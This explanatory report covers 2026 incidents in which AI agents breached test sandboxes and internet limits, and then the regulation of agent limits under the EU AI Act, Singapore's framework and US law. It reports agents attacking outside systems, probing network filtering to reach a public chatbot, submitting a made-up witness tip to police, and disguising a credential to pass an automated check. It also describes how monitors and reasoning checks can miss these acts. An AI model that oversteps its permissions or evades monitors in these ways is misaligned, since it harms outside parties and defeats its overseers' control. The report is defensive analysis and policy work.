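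Shared infrastructure is a weakness because one break-in can defeat several controls at once. Suppose a test environment has two controls, and each fails with probability p = 1%. If they fail independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Now suppose both depend on one shared service, and an agent has a chance c of taking over that service and getting past both. The chance of an escape is then

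P(escape) = c + (1 − c)p²

If c is only 0.5%, this comes to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times the risk with independent controls. A third control that relied on the same service would make almost no difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and arranged its network controls so that no single compromised component can give an agent internet access.

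People also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff considered an early warning and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

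### A false tip to the police

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in anywhere or sharing personal information. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

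Search Engine Journal reports that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. The department still objected to an AI system presenting something it made up as a witness's account, and called the two-month delay in telling the city "unacceptable".

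Anthropic could add form submissions to the list of prohibited actions, but the list might still miss a comment box or booking button on the next page. Least privilege is safer. If a task needs only reading, the browser can block all submissions, as OpenAI's plugin browser did in 2023.

The boundary is harder to draw when a task involves forms. An unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page. Limiting an agent to reading doesn't prevent every problem either, since Mythos 5 reached public data that was available only for a fee.

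Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the cyber incidents. Many began when the model was given an unclear or impossible task and tried to finish it anyway.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's testers told agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. They deliberately connected the agents to the live internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them.

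The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network. But according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the agents received no explicit rules about how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this a possible cause of what followed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions, though eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that AISI found no real-world harm.

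The 19 violations occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions is probably between 4% and 14%. The violations were also clustered, since 19 spread at random across 122 runs would have affected about 18 runs. This favours monitors that end a run at the first violation, because a perfect one would have prevented nine of the 19.

The AISI results show that naming a few forbidden systems doesn't tell an agent what to do about the rest of the internet. They don't measure how often the same models would overreach for a customer, such as when booking flights with their usual safeguards on. AISI's agents worked under very different conditions, with orders to attack something, no cyber filters, and an open internet connection without rules for its use.

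### Two and a half hours to stop a run

By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web when training its frontier models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached beyond the stored copy. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report on the incident.

The agent's task was to find information about a blog post's author. Its search tool returned irrelevant results. The agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files, but didn't find it. It then tested its network access, found a gap in the filtering, and used the gap to question a public chatbot. Once the chatbot had named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for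 more ways to reach the web.

OpenAI's monitor raised an alert in about 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced a rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, stopping the run took about two and a half hours. An automatic stop that worked would have saved most of that time, whereas an instant alert would have saved only a quarter of an hour. However, automatic stops would sometimes halt a run because of a false alarm.

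The questions did little damage. But OpenAI said its training had already correctly penalised this kind of behaviour, and the agent did it anyway. The company decided not to resume training that model.

(Some reports give the wrong date. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* puts the event on 2 September, but OpenAI's own account says the 20th.)

Most of the other failures took the developers far longer to notice.

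| Incident | Setting | How the limit failed | Time until the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | Evaluation | Not in force | About seven months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model do the same | Evaluation | Not in force | Up to three months |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own testing | Action not covered | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Evaluation | Breached | About a week |
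| OpenAI's agent reaches a chatbot | Training | Breached, then slow response | About 15 minutes |

A developer may notice an incident without telling the public. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The next section covers the US government's demand for disclosure.

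### New rules for evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic first stopped some of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic added a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

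Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't finish a task tends to look for other ways to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so the practices would be better if they also included a way for the model to give up.

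Anthropic now wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the second sentence becomes false, and the model may take it as evidence that whatever it can reach is simulated. The first sentence is still a valid instruction in that case. It takes no extra work to write, but it doesn't enforce the limit. FORGE-BENCH also found that agents overstep less when they are shown the rules.

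Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is decent evidence that such tasks can cause the problem, but not that they caused these incidents. A month-long freeze in April had already led Anthropic to flag more than 10% of its training environments for repair.

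### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 9 October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Previously, it had done this only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced its own policy, which called training without live internet access the responsible approach. The agent that reached the chatbot in September had escaped from an offline environment, although many headlines treated offline training as new. The pause after that escape covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. It gave the company time to strengthen the boundary before frontier training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated the company's position on offline training on 18 November.

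Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that the agents can still use browsers, applications and coding environments, all inside a closed system with a large indexed collection of saved web pages. They can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it.

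Released products kept their web access. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access for its customers. OpenAI's staff also kept using agents for practical work, with monitoring on every internal deployment that has tools.

### What OpenAI's own agents found

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents, running on the models with the strongest cyber skills, look for weaknesses in the new boundary. According to the company's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors.

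That claim does not rule out a route. The same agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that separate them from the host computer, and hidden ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it used the discoveries to strengthen its defences. UA.News reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities.

OpenAI now repeats these tests continuously to find flaws before an incident. But an attacker needs only one way through, and a search that finds many flaws suggests there are more. A clean result also provides limited reassurance if the next model is better at finding flaws than the agents that tested the boundary. OpenAI therefore has to repeat the tests with each stronger model, and the first test of a new model takes place behind a boundary that only weaker models have tried to break.

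### What isolation costs

Many people who read about the incidents asked why the companies didn't simply unplug their models. In September, an OpenAI security engineer quoted anonymously in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) complained of getting five to ten such comments on nearly every post. He answered that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

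Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger objection. InfoCom paraphrases him as saying that cutting the data centres off from the internet altogether would essentially mean moving the research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere". He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

OpenAI's stored web avoids part of this burden, because it cuts off the agents' route to the internet without requiring researchers to live beside the computers. But people outside can still connect, so developers have to secure that connection too. Adler's point about acting alone also applies to this cheaper version, because competitors who leave their agents online save money and time, while the websites that benefit from the restriction pay nothing for it.

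OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That seems justified, given that the company has just had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A stored copy of the web is also less realistic. On a stored booking page, for example, the last seat can't become unavailable while the agent is choosing. Public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet, so an offline score may not be comparable with a competitor's.

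Realistic simulations may also create a safety risk. The research model in Anthropic's July incidents spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was on a full replica. That conclusion was strange at the time, but it will often be correct now that developers train agents on a large copy of the web. A model that learns this in training might assume, after release, that the real internet is a replica too. There is no direct evidence yet that this happens. Developers could reduce the risk by teaching agents to treat every system as real, which would have little downside in a simulation.

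### When to reconnect

Anthropic says it will restore live access for evaluations once it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like the cases it reported. OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

Anthropic's condition is the clearer of the two, but it should specify a number for "reliably". The company's new measures blocked every reported case in testing, which is a good start, but the designers knew those cases, and there weren't very many. By the rule of three, a company can show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts if it catches about 300 in a row. The monitor's designers should not have seen those attempts beforehand.

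Someone has to stop an attempt after it is detected, so the condition for reconnecting should include the time from alert to halt, measured in unannounced drills. OpenAI would have failed such a drill in September even though its monitor worked. Reconnecting in stages would also make sense, beginning with sites whose owners have agreed to it. The university and the police department in Anthropic's October report hadn't agreed to take part in any evaluation.

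### What carries over to released agents

Released agents have protection that the models in the July incidents lacked. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Customers are also unlikely to tell an agent to attack a network, and Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

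That argument is good for cyberattacks but weaker for everything else. The October cases involved forms, maps and public dashboards, and many started with the kind of unclear or impossible request that customers make every day. A cyber filter isn't designed to block a tip form. The measures that blocked all the reported cases run during most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal agent use, but not necessarily in every customer's product.

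Selected Anthropic partners also have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing safety practices for them. The July findings apply more directly to these partners than to Fable 5 users.

OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment and the product's built-in controls as the model gets broader access. This shift is unavoidable, because an agent that books flights has to connect to airlines. As a result, the strongest limit, having no outside connection, is available mainly to developers and not to their customers.

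Monitoring can fill some of the gap, although it has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Fortune reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become much less revealing about potential misbehaviour. A monitor that checks an agent's actions is less exposed to both problems.

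A company that uses agents can't copy OpenAI's offline web, but it can copy some of the simpler changes. It can check from inside the agent's environment that blocked sites are unreachable, write its boundaries as instructions, and give the agent a way to report that a task is impossible. It can also practise switching the agent off. A travel company, for example, should know who is allowed to stop its agent if a monitor detects a run of bad bookings, and whether that person can do it within a few hours.

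## Laws, codes and official guidance on agent limits

A travel company that can't stop its agent within a few hours is taking a foolish risk, but as of late 2026 it probably isn't breaking any law written for AI. The binding rules apply mainly to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Companies that connect those models to booking or payment systems have plenty of official guidance but, for most uses, few duties under AI law.

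| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Who enforces it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that supply such models in the EU | European Commission | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | European Commission, through the AI Act | In use |
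| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use such systems | Mainly national authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Nobody | Published January 2026, revised in May |
| NIST's work on agents | Nobody | Nobody | In development |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Nobody | Signed September 2026 |
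| California's frontier law | Developers of frontier models | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier law | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Loss of control and tool access in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Its strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the code of practice gives them one way to show that they do.

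The relevant part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements some other way.

Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control under the broad definition discussed in the first section. A signatory can't skip this risk just because its model seems harmless. It must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

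The chapter's list of risk sources includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight, such as the model's degree of autonomy. A separate list of tendencies includes power-seeking. Signatories therefore have to consider both what a model can access and what it is inclined to do. But they must define the tiers by capability, so taking a tool away from a model doesn't move it to a lower tier. At most, this helps the developer argue that the risk at that tier is acceptable.

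Evaluators must also test the model with tools like those it will have in use, based on the integrations its developer plans and those the developer knows about for similar models. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to payment software should therefore test it with something comparable. The phrase "if such integrations are known" gives developers a reason not to ask customers what they are building, since they then have less to test.

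The code lists staged access as one of eight examples of safety measures. A developer might limit access to vetted users, widen it gradually based on monitoring, or withhold the model's weights at first. This describes the procedure better than OpenAI did when it launched plugins, because it makes expansion depend on what monitoring finds. However, the code sets no threshold for expanding access, and a signatory may choose other measures. The examples don't include approval gates or spending caps. An appendix on security includes sandboxes as protection against a model copying its own weights to an outside location.

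### When a new tool requires a new report

Before a signatory releases a model, it must write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The signatory must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think that its explanation has been materially undermined. The Commission's examples of what could undermine it include giving the model additional tools and materially changing how it is integrated into AI systems.

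Suppose a developer wants to add a connector that lets its assistant move money between bank accounts. If the developer argued in its report that the model was safe partly because it couldn't make payments, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before launching the connector, though it can reuse any parts that still hold. If the report already covered financial tools, the developer may not need to update it. This rewards developers for considering future tools early, but also for writing their original explanation as broadly as possible.

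The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations in a full assessment, while the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's general release lasted two days. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or they are about to release a better model.

The rule is weaker when a customer adds the tool. The developer has to update its report within a reasonable time of learning of the change, and it needs to document only what it knows about how its model is integrated. Developers often can't see what a customer's software does with a tool call.

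The deadlines for reporting serious incidents also start only when a signatory learns that its model was involved. It then has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to property. Signatories must monitor their models, but the deadlines do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems, and a five-day reporting limit would not have shortened that delay.

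The Commission can now enforce the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers well. When the code came out, the experts who led its drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

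### How OpenAI applies the code

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as the summary of its safety framework under the EU code and as the framework that California law requires. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and a separate American company is responsible in California.

The framework has three tiers for loss of control:

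| Tier | What the model can do unaided | How well it can evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but below the level of an expert | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation and the monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Escapes human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out |

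A tier 3 model could, for example, acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it, which is close to the classic idea of power-seeking. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

The public framework is vague about what OpenAI would do at each tier. Its safety section promises "appropriate" measures and mentions monitoring and expert advice, but not staged access or limits on tools. The security section is more specific, stating that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. Less than two months after OpenAI published the framework, its agents broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face. The default restrictions are useful, but outsiders can't check how well they work from the framework. The AI Office should be better able to do so, because signatories must give it the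 complete framework.

OpenAI's conditions for updating a model report are also narrower than the code's in three places:

- Where the code refers to changes in how a model is integrated into "AI systems", OpenAI refers to "OpenAI's systems", which leaves out customers' products.
- OpenAI's examples don't include giving a model additional tools.
- The code excuses a developer from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are all unchanged. OpenAI requires only that its capabilities have not materially changed.

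Under OpenAI's version of the last condition, a model that gained access to payments without becoming more capable might not need an updated report. These differences may come from summarising a long document, and the first two concern examples, which don't limit the underlying duty. OpenAI has signed the code, so the code's wording takes precedence. But all three omissions concern tools and integrations, and the Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI to correct them.

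### Human oversight and the supply chain

The AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include recruitment, deciding whether a person qualifies for credit, and safety functions in products such as machinery. An agent is not high-risk merely because it acts alone or has powerful tools.

Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a company could in principle let an agent run while somebody watches.

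Article 14 also requires the supplier to enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness may not help much. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a reminder about automation bias might not have changed that. A regulator would learn more about whether oversight works by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

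Article 25 covers companies that change another company's system. If a company takes a general assistant and uses it to screen job applicants, it becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and takes on the original supplier's duties. The original supplier must give it information and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give.

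An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of these rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 53 already applies, whether or not a model is put to high-risk use. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The required minimum includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and how it can interact with outside hardware and software, but not test results on long tasks. A developer could therefore supply every listed item without mentioning that its model tends to keep looking for a way around a blocked action. The general duty to explain limitations arguably covers that tendency, but this is unsettled.

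### Singapore's advice to companies that use agents

Singapore issued a framework that advises companies on deploying AI agents. Its digital minister announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

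The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers much of what the EU code leaves out. It advises companies to apply least privilege, have agents follow a set procedure where one exists, and plan how to take them offline. It also advises them to prefer access controls to prompt instructions. Under the framework, an agent should have no more authority than the person who authorises it and should stop for approval before irreversible actions such as payments. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

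A company that buys an agent from a supplier should settle responsibilities by contract and ask for features such as logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these features, the company should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software by default, because nobody has exhaustively tested what they do across several systems.

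Another case study illustrates the framework's principle that limits should be proportionate to risk. Dayos, a software company, rates each kind of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, such as password resets. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. The remaining 10%, including changes to security settings, are off limits to the agent.

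The reliability of the ratings depends on the judgments behind them. Dayos puts requests for access in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but they can't undo what somebody read in the meantime. A regular audit would find the mistake too late to prevent that person from reading it.

To address reviewer fatigue, IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, state the risk clearly, and track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer approving every payment within two seconds, for example, would be a clear sign of a problem.

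### NIST's standards work

The American equivalent is less advanced. In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out plans to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity. NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and it wants to strengthen US technological dominance. The guidelines will be voluntary.

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as complete sets of security controls adapted to a particular kind of system. The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The overlays build on a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies already have to use, so they may reach government systems sooner than private ones.

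Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that NIST's agent standards could come to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. For example, a bank might require its software suppliers to meet a NIST standard because it expects its supervisor to ask about it.

### Federal promises and state laws in the United States

The federal government does not require limits on agents. A June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing, under which developers would need the government's permission. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could usefully check whether a sandbox blocks internet access, but the accord is voluntary and no court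 can enforce it.

In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that companies disclose incidents. That summer, developers had reported some of their agents' escapes late or not at all. Disclosure would help other companies fix the same weaknesses, but it doesn't limit what agents may do. The accord also gives the government no power to punish a company that leaves something out.

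State laws are firmer. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Two of the routes to such an incident clearly involve agents: a model evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

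California's rules also cover models before release. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. These rules matter because most of the known incidents happened before release. When a model deceives its developer to get past controls, the developer must report it only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get past an automated check, but the reporting rule probably wouldn't have applied because the model did this to finish a research task.

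New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies which tools a company's agent may have or when a person must approve an action.

### A payment system in Ghent

Suppose a flooring wholesaler in Ghent builds its own agent by connecting a frontier model to the software that pays its suppliers. The model's developer has signed the EU code. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, emails suppliers about discrepancies and pays any invoice up to 10,000 euros.

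Paying invoices is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The table shows who has to do what under the Act and the code.

| Precaution | Who must take it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model with payment tools before releasing it | The developer, if it expects such use | Code of practice |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limitations to the wholesaler | The developer | AI Act, Article 53 |
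| Make sure suppliers' staff know they are dealing with an AI system | The wholesaler, unless it is obvious | AI Act, Article 50 |
| Assess the integration before launch | Nobody | – |
| Cap payments or have a person approve them | Nobody | – |
| Make sure somebody can stop the agent | Nobody | – |
| Tell the developer if the agent makes bad payments | Nobody | – |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes responsible for another company's model itself only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The wholesaler doesn't take on that responsibility by connecting the model to a tool.

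If a fraudster sent forged invoices for 9,500 euros each and the agent paid 40 of them before anybody noticed, the wholesaler would lose 380,000 euros. A cap on total daily payments would limit the loss, but no rule for AI requires one. If the developer heard about the fraud, it would have to decide whether this counted as serious harm to property, which it would have to report within 15 days. But the developer may well not hear about it, because the wholesaler has no duty to tell it. The code only has developers tell customers how they can report incidents.

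Other laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law applies if the invoices contain personal data, and payment law governs how the bank checks who is paying. But the agent used the wholesaler's own credentials, so the bank may treat the payments as authorised. OpenAI tells its customers, which would include a wholesaler using its models, that they are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations.

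The result would be different if the wholesaler were a bank, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial companies since January 2025. The Act requires them to assess the risks before they sign a contract for an outside technology service, and this assessment is very close to the one described in an earlier section.

It also changes if the wholesaler lets the agent decide which self-employed floor fitters may pay in instalments. The agent would then be judging whether individual people are creditworthy, which is a high-risk use. From December 2027, the wholesaler would have to design the system for effective human oversight, be able to stop it, and have a written agreement with the developer on information and assistance. The law would then attach far more duties to refusing a fitter 600 euros of credit than to sending 380,000 euros to a fraudster. This makes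 sense for a law meant mainly to protect people's health, safety and rights, but it leaves much of the risk from an agent's access uncovered.

### Whether the limits should be binding

Developers have a fair argument for keeping the details out of law, because agents change quickly and a rule can require a method that is no longer the best. A 2025 law requiring human approval of every command a coding agent ran would have ruled out Anthropic's auto mode, which caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's test. Guidance is easier to correct. Singapore revised its framework after four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies, while the experts who drafted the EU's chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years.

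A regulator also knows less than the company about what an agent needs. An EU regulator, for example, is poorly placed to judge whether 10,000 euros is a sensible limit for a flooring wholesaler's agent. If the rules list required controls in detail, the wholesaler might complete the list and ignore forged invoices.

The main argument for binding limits is that a failure can harm outsiders who did not control the precautions. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests. A common rule would also answer Steven Adler's objection to one developer isolating its agents when others do not. Voluntary commitments are easy to weaken. OpenAI can revise its framework and publish the changes up to 30 days later, so the public may learn of a looser limit only after it has taken effect.

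The arguments about speed and knowledge are much stronger against laws that prescribe particular methods than against laws that require a result. The EU code already requires a result from developers, who must keep the risk acceptable but may choose how. A similar rule for users of agents could require any company that lets an agent make payments to set a maximum loss and name someone who can stop the agent. The wholesaler would choose its own maximum, and its payment software probably already has a setting for it.

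Even a rule this simple would need a clear scope. If it applied only to "agents", a company could avoid it by calling its product something else. If it applied to any software that can send money without a person's approval, it would close that loophole but also cover the standing orders that companies have used for decades. Lawmakers could exempt payments where a person has fixed the recipient and the amount in advance, since a forged invoice can't change either.
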